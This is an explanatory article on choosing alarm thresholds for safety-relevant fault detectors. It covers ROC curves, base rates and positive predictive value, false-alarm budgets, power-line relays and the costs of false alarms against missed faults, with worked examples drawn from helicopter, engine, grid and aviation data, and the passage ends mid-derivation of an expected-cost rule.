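# Setting alarm thresholds for safety-relevant fault detectors: false alarms, missed faults and the difference between advising and acting

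## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A fault detector is a device or program that monitors equipment through sensors and raises an alarm when the readings suggest that something has broken or is about to break. Railways use detectors to find overheating wheel bearings, and helicopter operators use them to find damaged gears. A detector is safety-relevant if the fault it is meant to detect could injure people or wreck equipment.

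Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy machine, and a missed fault is a fault that triggers no alarm. How often each happens depends heavily on the threshold, the chosen score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

### From measurements to a score

Sensors produce far more readings than anyone could check by eye, so a detector first reduces them to a single score, which should be low for a healthy machine and high for a faulty one.

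Sometimes the score is a physical quantity. Vibrationdata's *Machinery Vibration Monitoring*, a vibration engineer's guide, describes the usual arrangement for pumps, fans and motors. A sensor on the casing picks up the vibration, and a monitor calculates the root mean square (a kind of average) of its velocity in millimetres per second. The calculation covers frequencies between roughly 10 and 1,000 cycles per second, typically over one second at a time.

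Other scores need more processing. In *Signal Detection Theory Applied to Helicopter Transmission Diagnostic Thresholds*, Dempsey, Keller and Wade (2008) studied vibration data from US Army helicopters. To score a bearing, the onboard system takes the part of the vibration that is not synchronized with the shaft's rotation, keeps only the frequency bands that belong to that bearing, and combines them into one number called bearing energy.

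A score can also come from a trained model. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to compress and then rebuild the readings of 21 sensors on NASA's simulated jet engines. They used only data from the earlier, presumably healthy, part of each engine's life. The network rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the mean squared difference between the real and rebuilt readings. No one could tell from engineering knowledge what score is worrying, so they set the threshold at the mean score on the training data plus a chosen multiple (2.5, for example) of the standard deviation.

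### The threshold and the four outcomes

Scores vary among healthy machines and among faulty ones. Simon (2011), in *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric*, a NASA memorandum on engine diagnostics, lists sensor noise, ambient conditions, changes in load and ordinary deterioration among the causes. The healthy and faulty ranges therefore overlap, and a threshold placed anywhere in the overlap leaves some machines on the wrong side. A threshold could separate the two groups without error only if every healthy machine scored below every faulty one.

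Each decision has one of four outcomes. A faulty machine that scores above the threshold is counted as a detected fault, or true positive, and one that scores below it as a missed fault, or false negative. A healthy machine that scores above the threshold is counted as a false alarm, or false positive, and one that scores below it as a true negative.

The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that do not. The false-alarm rate is the share of decisions on healthy equipment that raise an alarm. The detection rate and false-alarm rate at a given threshold make up an operating point.

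The helicopter data show how fast the operating point can move. Two Black Hawks had damaged oil-cooler fan bearings for eight months, and four others in the same unit had sound ones. Dempsey and colleagues fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each group's bearing-energy readings and calculated the share of each curve above each of four possible thresholds.

| Threshold (bearing energy) | Detection rate, per reading | False-alarm rate, per reading |
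|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The two zeros come from rounding. Dempsey and colleagues also report that the threshold of 7 lies 2.68 standard deviations above the healthy average and the threshold of 8 lies 3.47 above it. According to the bell-curve table from NIST, the US standards institute, *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, about 0.4% and 0.03% of healthy readings fall beyond those distances. The 0.4% rate hardly matters for one bearing, but a thousand bearings with one reading a day each would produce about four false alarms every day. These percentages are uncertain because they come from the far tail of a curve fitted to four healthy helicopters, one of which had readings that overlapped the faulty ones.

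A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of readings, days, flights or incidents. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives an extreme example. A one-megawatt data centre in orbit might have 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, which makes 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alerts to one every ten days, the false-alarm rate per test has to stay below about 1 in 86 billion. That requires a threshold nearly seven standard deviations from normal, where the detector can easily miss a fault that develops slowly.

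### The ROC curve

An engineer can lower the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plot each operating point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The line through the points is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The name comes from radar. According to *A Case Study Comparing ROC and PRC Curves for Imbalanced Data*, the curves date from work on radar receivers in 1941, and specialists in machine health later adopted them.

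The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm and both rates are 0. It ends in the top right corner, where the threshold is so low that everything raises an alarm and both rates are 1. Random guessing produces the diagonal between these corners, while a good detector's curve rises steeply and passes close to the top left corner. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

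Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve. A better curve requires a better score, which usually means better sensors or better processing. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) shows one detector at two points on its curve. The detector misses 1.69% of faults when the threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms, and it raises false alarms on 1.42% of healthy cases when the threshold is set to allow 5% missed faults.

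ROC curves can make a detector look better than it is. Simon points out that the curve depends on the severity of the faults in the test data as well as on the method, since big faults are easier to detect. A test set full of badly damaged parts will produce a good curve that gives little indication of how well the method detects hairline cracks. The curve also doesn't show how common faults are, and in safety work they are usually rare.

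### A running example

This example uses an invented fleet of 1,000 machines, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A detector scores each machine once a day, which makes 365,000 machine-days a year. A fault appears on 1 machine-day in 10,000, or 36.5 times a year. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on healthy machine-days and 3.61 on faulty ones. The detector scores each fault only once, although real faults often last long enough to be scored on several days.

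A gap of 3.61 standard deviations is realistic for a good detector. Dempsey and colleagues measured gaps of 3.28 to 4.66 for their oil-cooler bearings, depending on the threshold. The area under the invented detector's ROC curve is about 0.995, which looks close to perfect.

Now take two thresholds, 2.33 and 3.72, and call the resulting operating points A and B. The normal table supplies all four rates.

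At point A, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean healthy score. On a bell curve, 0.0099 of healthy scores lie above it, so the false-alarm rate is 1% per machine-day. The mean faulty score is 3.61 standard deviations above the healthy mean, which puts the threshold 3.61 − 2.33 = 1.28 standard deviations below the faulty mean. The share of faulty scores above the threshold is 0.8997, so the detection rate is 90%.

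At point B, the threshold is 3.72. Healthy scores exceed it at a rate of 0.01% per machine-day, which is the false-alarm rate. The threshold is 0.11 standard deviations above the faulty mean of 3.61, so 46% of faulty scores exceed it, which is the detection rate.

Multiplying by 36.5 faults and roughly 365,000 healthy machine-days gives a year's results:

| | Point A (threshold 2.33) | Point B (threshold 3.72) |
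|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 46% |
| False-alarm rate, per machine-day | 1% | 0.01% |
| Faults detected a year | about 33 | about 17 |
| Faults missed a year | about 4 | about 20 |
| False alarms a year | about 3,650 | about 37 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 31% |

### Base rate and positive predictive value

The last row of the table matters most to the people who answer the alarms. It gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that point to a real fault. This value depends on both rates of the operating point and on the base rate, which is how often a fault is present among the cases the detector judges. In the invented fleet, the base rate is 0.0001 per machine-day.

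Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the three. Write *p* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. The rule says that the probability of a fault given an alarm equals the probability of an alarm given a fault, times the probability of a fault, divided by the overall probability of an alarm:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm)

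The top line is *D* × *p*. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either a fault is present and the detector catches it, with probability *pD*, or no fault is present and the detector raises an alarm anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding these gives the bottom line, and so

positive predictive value = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula for medical tests, with disease in place of fault. The formula gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or 0.9%, for point A and 0.0000456 / (0.0000456 + 0.00009999), or 31%, for point B.

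When faults are rare, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. If the detector at point A caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because the 3,650 false alarms would remain. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about *p* times *D*, which means false alarms must be roughly as rare as faults.

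An alarm at point A is still informative. Before the alarm, the odds of a fault on a given machine that day are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies those odds by *D*/*F*, which is 90, so the machine is far more likely to be faulty than its neighbours but is still almost certainly healthy. At point B, an alarm multiplies the odds by about 4,560.

This gap between test results and daily experience surprises organisations. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates it with an imaginary cargo scanner that screens 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner detects 90 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Its developers are pleased with its 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. Its operators, whose view is equally accurate, see 590 alarms, of which 15% are real.

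The jet-engine detector has the same problem, even at a much higher base rate of faults. On the simplest set of simulated engines, Sánchez and colleagues report a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 3.4% per window of readings, with faults in 0.8% of windows, so only about 20% of the alarms were real. The detector may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because they labelled an engine as degraded only in the last tenth of its life, and an alarm on genuine early wear would have counted as false.

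### Advising and acting

This arithmetic does not cover what happens after the alarm. In advisory use, the detector informs a person, who decides whether to look at other evidence, inspect the machine, wait or dismiss the alarm.

In autonomous use, the alarm itself triggers the action, such as a shutdown. Nobody reviews the alarm before the action begins.

One sensor can be used for both advising and acting. Vibrationdata's guide gives the example of a 500-kilowatt pump that normally vibrates at 1.8 millimetres per second. At about 2.9, the monitor alerts the staff, who can then plan maintenance. At a second threshold, it shuts the pump down automatically. That threshold is between 7.1 and 8.9, depending on how critical the machine is and what an unplanned stop would cause. Sánchez and colleagues want their detector's alerts to prompt an expert's review, and they rule out "immediate autonomous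 engine shutdown".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, count triggering a safe stop as a safety function. They also count detecting a need for maintenance if skipping that maintenance could lead to physical harm. The draft treats both false negatives and false positives as possible malfunctions. It does not specify how many false positives are acceptable to avoid one false negative, which depends on the consequences of each error and on how much the detector may do without a person's decision.

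In the invented fleet, point A produces about ten alarms a day, with a real one roughly every eleven days, and misses 4 faults a year. Point B produces about one alarm a week, nearly a third of them real, and misses 20 faults a year. Which point is right may depend on who or what acts on the alarm.

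## Choosing a threshold under a false-alarm budget

Points A and B are two of the many operating points on the invented detector's curve, and someone has to choose among them. In one common method, the people who run the equipment set a false-alarm budget, which is a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, before looking at any threshold. They then choose the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that stay under the ceiling. They don't need to estimate how serious a missed fault would be, only to judge how many false alarms the staff can handle.

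Suppose the crew that looks after the invented fleet can handle one wasted inspection a day. The detector makes 1,000 decisions a day, so the budget is a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per machine-day. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the budget. From the normal table, this threshold is 3.09. It is 0.52 standard deviations below the faulty mean of 3.61, so the detection rate is 70%. In a year the crew would get about 365 false alarms and 25 real ones, and the detector would miss 11 faults.

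### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on knowing whether any single hypothesis was true. For a fault detector, the hypothesis is that the machine is healthy, and an alarm rejects it.

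Their sample rule compares a number calculated from the observations with a fixed limit, as an alarm threshold does. Someone who follows such a rule might reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times, but would learn nothing about whether the hypothesis at hand was true. A false-alarm rate has the same limitation, so judging a particular alarm also requires the base rate.

Neyman and Pearson did not say how large the false-alarm budget should be. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. The answer depends on matters outside mathematics, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine.

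Mathematically, the way to get the most detection from a given false-alarm budget is to rank the possible readings by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a faulty machine produces a reading than a healthy one does. The alarm list starts with the readings that have the highest ratio and continues down the ranking until the false alarms use up the budget. Each added reading raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and its ratio is the first increase divided by the second. Any other list with the same false-alarm rate replaces some of these readings with ones that have a lower ratio, so it detects fewer faults.

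In the invented fleet, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold on the score is the best possible rule. A score of 2.33 is about 7 times as common on faulty machines as on healthy ones, and a score of 3.09 is about 100 times as common. Real scores are less regular. If very high and very low scores both point to a fault, a single threshold catches fewer faults than the false-alarm budget allows.

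*Optimal Threshold Functions for Fault Detection and Isolation* (Stoustrup, Niemann and Harbo, 2003) proposes minimizing the larger of the two error rates rather than starting from a false-alarm budget. This amounts to making the two rates equal. In the invented fleet, that puts the threshold halfway between the two means, at about 1.8, where both error rates are 3.6%. The detector would miss one or two faults a year, but it would raise about 36 false alarms a day, or roughly 370 for each real alarm. Equal rates are a poor guide when healthy machine-days outnumber faulty ones by 10,000 to 1.

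### Starting from the detection rate

Sometimes the detection rate has to be fixed first, for instance because a safety case is based on the detector catching 99% of faults. The threshold is then set to meet that rate, and the false-alarm rate follows from it. To catch 99% of faults, the invented detector needs a threshold of 1.28, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the faulty mean. About 10% of healthy scores are above that, so it would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

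Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, do the same using data instead of known curves. In one of their simulations, the faulty scores average only one standard deviation above the healthy ones. To miss no more than half of the faults, a user has to accept a ceiling on the false-alarm rate of more than 20%. If the true curves were known, a 16% ceiling would be enough. The difference allows for error in estimating the curves from a limited sample.

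Now suppose the fleet's managers want both targets, 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms per machine-day. The first requires a threshold of 1.28 or lower and the second a threshold of 3.09 or higher, so no threshold will do. The managers can relax a target or get a better detector. The size of the improvement is easy to work out. The healthy mean has to be 3.09 standard deviations below the threshold and the faulty mean 2.33 above it, so the gap between the means has to be at least

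3.09 + 2.33 = 5.42 standard deviations,

against the 3.61 that the detector has. Cutting the noise in the score by a third would be enough. So would a feature that responds half as strongly again to the fault.

A third option is to let the detector abstain. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, point out that when two groups overlap heavily, even someone who knew both distributions exactly might be unable to keep both error rates within their limits. They use two thresholds. In a fault detector, a score above the upper one would raise an alarm, a score below the lower one would pass the machine as healthy, and anything in between would go to someone or something else for another look. Rava and Gang choose the pair that leaves the fewest cases undecided while meeting both limits. They count errors only among the cases that received a definite answer, because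 otherwise a detector could look accurate by rarely deciding.

With thresholds of 1.28 and 3.09, almost 100 healthy machines in the fleet would get a second look each day. This may add little work if the second look is another automatic test, but if it is an inspection, the crew would be back to the workload it had under the 99% target.

### Setting the threshold on data

In the invented fleet, the scores follow known bell curves, but for a real detector engineers have to estimate the threshold from a sample of scores. They need separate data for each step. They train the detector on one set of records and choose the threshold on a second, the validation data. A threshold based on the training records would be too low, because a model tends to score the healthy records it learned from lower than new ones. Engineers then freeze the threshold and measure the false-alarm and missed-fault rates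 on a third set, the test data, which they have not used before. These are the rates to report, even if the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. Adjusting the threshold at that stage would turn the test data into more validation data.

A threshold that only just meets the false-alarm budget on sample data will often exceed it in use. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets and in each one picked the lowest threshold whose false-alarm rate in the sample was no more than 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several held-out portions of the data, did no better. A sample rate is too low about as often as it is too high, and a threshold that only just meets the budget leaves no margin for this error.

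Tong and colleagues fix this by ranking the healthy validation scores and moving the threshold further up the ranking. With 1,000 healthy scores and a 5% budget, the simple rule leaves 50 scores above the threshold. Their formula leaves 38, which gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget.

With too few scores, no threshold can give that confidence. For a budget *F*, the chance that all *n* healthy scores fall below the true cut-off is (1 − *F*) to the power *n*, in which case even the highest is too low to serve as the threshold. Keeping this chance under 5% takes at least 59 healthy scores for a 5% budget and 2,995 for the fleet's 0.1% budget. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, and 2,995 readings from one machine on one afternoon are not.

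### A budget for power-line relays

Protective relays on electrical grids act without human approval. A relay measures the voltage and current on a line. When it detects a fault, such as a short circuit, it trips, signaling a circuit breaker to disconnect the line.

Relay engineers describe the two errors as failures of dependability and security. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, defines dependability as the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, and security (not in the sense of cybersecurity) as the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. A relay lacks dependability if it fails to trip on a fault or trips too slowly, and lacks security if it trips on a healthy line. Raising the threshold increases security but reduces dependability.

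Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, applied a false-alarm budget to four fault detectors. They used 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line, each a one-second recording of 48 voltage and current channels. Every 2.5 milliseconds, the detectors evaluated the latest 20 milliseconds of data, called a window. Three detectors were trained on examples: a set of boosted decision trees, a neural network that used the raw waveforms, and a logistic regression, which scores a window with a weighted sum of its features. The fourth, a simple reference, measured the imbalance between the currents in the line's three phases.

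Oelhaf and colleagues fixed the budget at 1 false window in 1,000 before the final test. In each run they trained the detector on some of the faults, used others to pick the threshold with the fewest misses within the budget, and measured the rates on a fifth of the faults, which they had held back. They kept all the windows from one fault together because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, and splitting them up would have put near-copies of the test windows in the training data. Five ways of dividing the data and three random starts made 15 runs per detector, or 60 in all.

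The table gives the averages. The onset window is the first to include any of the fault, and it may include only a small part. "Developed fault" refers to the windows after that.

| Detector | ROC area | False-alarm rate, per healthy window | Miss rate, per developed-fault window | Miss rate, per onset window | Incidents with a false assertion after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.079% | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
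| Neural network | 0.9997 | 0.078% | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 0.092% | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| Unbalance reference | 0.970 | 0.089% | 38.3% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

The three learned detectors all have ROC areas above 0.999 and similar false-alarm rates, yet the logistic regression misses about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees. The ROC area does not reflect this difference because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, while the budget allows only rates up to 0.001. A detector that caught no faults at rates within the budget and every fault at higher rates would still have an area of 0.999.

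The reference detector is a real case in which no threshold is good enough. It responds to imbalance, and a short circuit across all three phases is balanced, so under the budget it missed 98.6% of the windows with that kind of fault. Oelhaf and colleagues also tested it without the budget, at the threshold that brought its two error rates closest together. It still missed 18% of developed-fault windows, and its false-alarm rate was 43 times the budget.

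On the held-out faults, each detector's average false-alarm rate was within the budget, but 17 of the 60 runs exceeded it, the worst by a factor of 1.9. Oelhaf and colleagues reported these overshoots but did not adjust the thresholds, because that would have required using the test data. A utility that installs one detector with one threshold gets the result of a single run, not the average, so it would want a margin of the kind Tong and colleagues calculate.

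Detectors miss many more faults under tighter false-alarm budgets. At 1 false window in 10,000, the logistic regression misses 16% of developed-fault windows, and at 1 in 100,000 it misses 46%. Of the two best detectors, the neural network misses fewer windows than the boosted trees at 1 in 10,000 (0.04% against 0.2%) but more at 1 in 100,000 (3.1% against 1.6%), so engineers need to set the budget before they choose the detector. The figures for the strictest budget are uncertain because the roughly 320,000 healthy windows in each validation set allow only about three false windows.

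### Windows, incidents and operations

After the breaker had cleared the fault, only 0.12% to 0.16% of windows produced a false assertion, meaning a score above the threshold, but 11% to 19% of incidents had at least one. The per-incident rate matters more to a utility, because its staff deal with incidents rather than individual windows.

If false alarms struck independently, the chance of at least one in *n* healthy windows would be

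1 − (1 − *F*) to the power *n*,

where *F* is the false-alarm rate per window. The study's counts imply about 160 healthy windows after each clearing. For the boosted trees, whose rate after clearing is 0.138%, the formula gives about 20%. The measured figure is 11.3%, because the false windows come in clusters, on average about two to an affected incident. Leftover disturbance on the line probably upsets several overlapping windows in a row. A rule that waits for several high scores before tripping would remove some of these, but not the longer clusters.

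Repeated scoring also helps detection, because one high score is enough to trigger a response. The logistic regression missed 2% of developed-fault windows but failed to respond within 40 milliseconds to only 0.23% of faults. However, in 11% of the faults it detected, its score fell back below the threshold while the fault was still present.

These results come from simulated faults with ideal sensors. The recordings contain no non-fault disturbances, such as the surge from energizing a transformer, so the false-alarm rates could be much higher on a real line. Oelhaf and colleagues do not consider the detectors ready for use.

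Utilities use yet another measure for relays in service. They divide the number of misoperations, which include failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips, by the total number of times that protection systems operated. Periods when nothing operates are not counted, so the result is closer to the share of alarms that are wrong than to a false-alarm rate, and it depends on how common faults are. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers one region of the US grid, shows higher misoperation rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when relays operate less often. On the highest-voltage lines, the rate has ranged from about 12% to 30%, but ReliabilityFirst is not very worried because the number of misoperations there is small.

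WECC, the body responsible for the western grid, reports a misoperation rate of 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025 in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Six of that quarter's misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC considers these more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer, and more distant relays have to clear it. Unnecessary trips, however, were by far the largest category of reported misoperations in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory investigation for the US Department of Energy. A well-chosen threshold also has to be set correctly in the device, and incorrect settings were the leading cause of misoperations in WECC's figures, with 17 cases.

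### From a rate to an alarm load

Alarm load is the number of alarms that people receive in a given time. The expected number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of decisions the detector makes on healthy equipment in that time. Dividing the tolerable number of false alarms by that number of decisions gives the budget as a maximum false-alarm rate.

The number of false alarms a day depends as much on how often the detector decides as on its false-alarm rate. In the invented fleet, a rate of 0.1% means one false alarm a day. A relay detector that decides every 2.5 milliseconds makes 34.6 million decisions a day, so the same rate would mean about 34,600 false windows a day on a line with nothing wrong. In the quiet stretch well before each fault, the learned detectors had rates between 0.002% and 0.023%. Even 0.002% would mean about 700 false windows a day, although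 these rates come from one-second simulations, which are a weak basis for predicting a whole day.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, started from how often a detector makes a decision. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, tested 11 detectors on records from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely reported detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and left each site to decide how many false alarms its control room can tolerate.

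The same false-alarm rate can still produce different numbers of alarms. One of the neural networks gave about one score for every 20 readings, or 144 a day, so at a 0.1% false-alarm rate it would raise about one false alarm a week.

Blakely created the faults in this study by altering stretches of normal records to imitate cyberattacks, for instance by making a sensor drift or replaying old readings in place of live ones. The alterations had four levels of severity. The results below are for the second level, at which the altered values stay within the plant's normal limits and so would not trigger a simple limit alarm. Each figure is the share of altered readings that the best detector of its type flagged at the 0.1% budget. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as measuring how far a set of readings lies from its usual pattern.

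| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Degraded sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Coupled channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Imitated operator changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
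| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Detection rates differ between the columns even though the false-alarm budget is the same. The neural networks lost nearly all their ability to detect faults on the real plant, and the share of oscillating-flow readings that the classical detectors caught fell from 100% to 6%. None of the detectors caught the replayed readings, presumably because a replayed healthy reading is still a healthy reading. The low figures are somewhat less bad than they look, since a disturbance that lasts an hour covers 120 readings, and a detector that flags 10% of those would raise 12 alarms.

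One classical detector scored readings by how fast they were changing. When Blakely shifted a channel by a constant amount, the detector's ROC area was 0.5, no better than guessing, because a constant shift doesn't change the differences between later readings. When Blakely pinned sensors at a fixed value, the area fell to about 0.44. A frozen reading changes less than a healthy one, so the broken sensors had the lowest scores, and lowering the threshold would have flagged the healthy ones first. Other detectors in the same test caught the frozen sensors easily.

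Blakely set the thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, so the detectors' false-alarm rates in later operation might exceed the declared budget of 0.1%. The two processes differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the simulation. Whatever the cause, an operator would need to measure the detection rate at the budget on its own plant.

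### One budget for 100,000 channels

The orbital data centre described earlier is an extreme case of this arithmetic. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, the tolerable number is 0.1 false alerts a day across 100,000 channels, each tested once a second. That makes 8.64 billion tests a day, which gives the paper's ceiling of 1 false alarm in 86 billion tests. At the 0.1% that suited the invented fleet, the station would raise 8.6 million false alerts a day. The calculation holds whether or not the channels are independent, because expected numbers of false alerts add up either way. Correlation only affects whether the false alerts come one at a time or in bursts.

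A reading can be above or below its expected value, so the false-alarm rate is the area in both tails of the bell curve. That area falls to 1 in 86 billion at 6.79 standard deviations, which is the threshold. Testing ten times a second would raise it to 7.11, and monitoring a single node with 10,000 channels would lower it to 6.44. Ten times as many tests add only about a third of a standard deviation because the tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly.

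Detection suffers far more. At a 0.1% budget, the invented fleet's detector catches a fault that shifts a reading by 3.61 standard deviations 70% of the time. With a threshold of 6.79, it would catch the same fault less than once in 1,000 tests. To be caught 90% of the time, a fault has to shift the reading by 6.79 + 1.28 = 8.07 standard deviations, and one that develops slowly may do a lot of damage before it gets that far. The threshold also assumes that readings follow the bell curve, but real sensors have loose connections and corrupted bits, which produce wild readings far more often than the curve predicts.

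The paper's solution keeps hard limits on single channels for immediate protection, but it no longer treats every reading on every channel as a separate decision about whether to alert someone. Other rules detect deviations that persist or grow quickly, tests that combine several sensors diagnose the fault, and comparisons across the whole fleet detect slow wear.

Making fewer decisions allows a higher false-alarm probability for each one. Suppose the detector checked one combined score for each of the station's 200 computing cartridges once an hour. It would make 4,800 decisions a day, so the budget would be 1 false alarm in 48,000 decisions and the threshold about 4.1 standard deviations. Hourly checks could delay detection by up to an hour, which is usually acceptable for a worn pump but not for a short circuit.

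## What false alarms and missed faults cost

A false-alarm budget limits the workload but doesn't show whether the limit is sensible. The crew that accepts one wasted inspection a day misses 11 faults a year. Whether that is too many depends on the cost of a wasted inspection and the cost of a missed fault.

### The price of a false alarm

A mild false alarm takes up some of a mechanic's time. A worse one stops a machine, delays everything that depends on it and sends a working part to a repair shop.

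Aviation has some of the best figures because repair shops test the parts that airlines remove and record "no fault found" if a part passes. Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1*, report that most engineers who work on avionics (aircraft electronics) estimate that 30% to 50% of the parts removed from any given system pass the test. In their hypothetical example, a fleet flies 30,000 hours a year with a unit that fails every 300 hours, and each of the 100 returns a year costs £10,000. At the 50% rate, the fleet spends £500,000 a year on sound units of that one type. This excludes the cost of diagnosis at the aircraft, spare parts and lost flying time.

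Operators' own figures are in a similar range. FlightGlobal reported from an airline meeting in September 1995 that British Airways had a no-fault-found rate of 38%, which cost it £34 million a year. Thai Airways had a rate above 50% for one cockpit-display unit on its Boeing 747-400s. According to Aircraft IT MRO (2020), some South American air forces found no fault in 20% of unscheduled removals. *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* (Pelham, 2020) quotes estimates of $200,000 per aircraft a year for airlines and $2 billion a year for the US Defense Department.

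Not all of this money went on false alarms. Some of the parts had intermittent faults, such as a loose connection that fails only in flight, and Pelham warns that a shop that misses such a fault sends a defective part back into service. In other cases the alarm was right, but mechanics removed three units when only one was bad. Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005) quotes Adrian Paull, a Honeywell vice president, as saying that for some airlines the cost of removing several parts "pales in comparison to delaying an aircraft". That choice makes financial sense for those airlines because the manufacturer pays for the tests under warranty, so the cost of a false alarm depends on whose costs one counts.

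Needless work also wears the equipment, as Pelham notes, and gives mechanics another chance to make a mistake. Frequent false alarms also reduce trust, and people who receive too many respond less.

Published error rates need careful reading before anyone uses them to calculate costs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports a congressman's statement that the F-35 fighter's maintenance software had an "80-percent false-positive rate". This presumably means that 80% of its alarms were wrong, because the aircraft could hardly have flown if the software had flagged 80% of all healthy parts.

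### The price of a missed fault

Missing a fault usually costs more than repairing it early. *Age and Condition-Based Preventive Replacement Timing for Periodic Aircraft Maintenance Checks* (Freeman, van Kessel and Verhagen, 2021) uses removal and repair records from several airlines to study an air-conditioning compressor on wide-body aircraft. The compressor fails by overheating. If mechanics remove it in time, they replace the parts that cause the heat, for about $10,000. Otherwise the air bearing becomes unstable and damages the rotor, bearings and housing, and the repair costs about $25,000.

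Engines are far more expensive. Koops (2018), in *ROC-based Business Case Analysis for Predictive Maintenance*, collected estimates for failures of turbine blades:

| Consequence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Inspection on the aircraft after a false alarm | $200 |
| Shop visit after a false alarm | $2,000 |
| Shop visit after a failure | $12,000 to $700,000 |
| Damage to the rest of the engine after a failure in flight | $500,000 |
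| Replacing an engine away from base | $100,000 (failure on the ground) or $250,000 (in flight) |
| Lost earnings while the aircraft is grounded | $266,000 (failure on the ground) or $372,000 (in flight) |

A failure in flight therefore costs at least $1.1 million, more than 5,000 times as much as a false alarm that an inspection can settle. None of these rows covers a fatal accident.

### The expected-cost rule

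These prices lead to a rule for when to raise an alarm. Write *K* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss, meaning the extra cost of missing a fault compared with catching it. Suppose that, given the score, the probability of a fault is *q*. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*K*, because it wastes money only if the machine is healthy. Staying silent has an expected cost of *qM*. The alarm is cheaper when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*K*, which is the same as

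*q* / (1 − *q*) > *K* / *M*, or *q* > *K* / (*K* + *M*).

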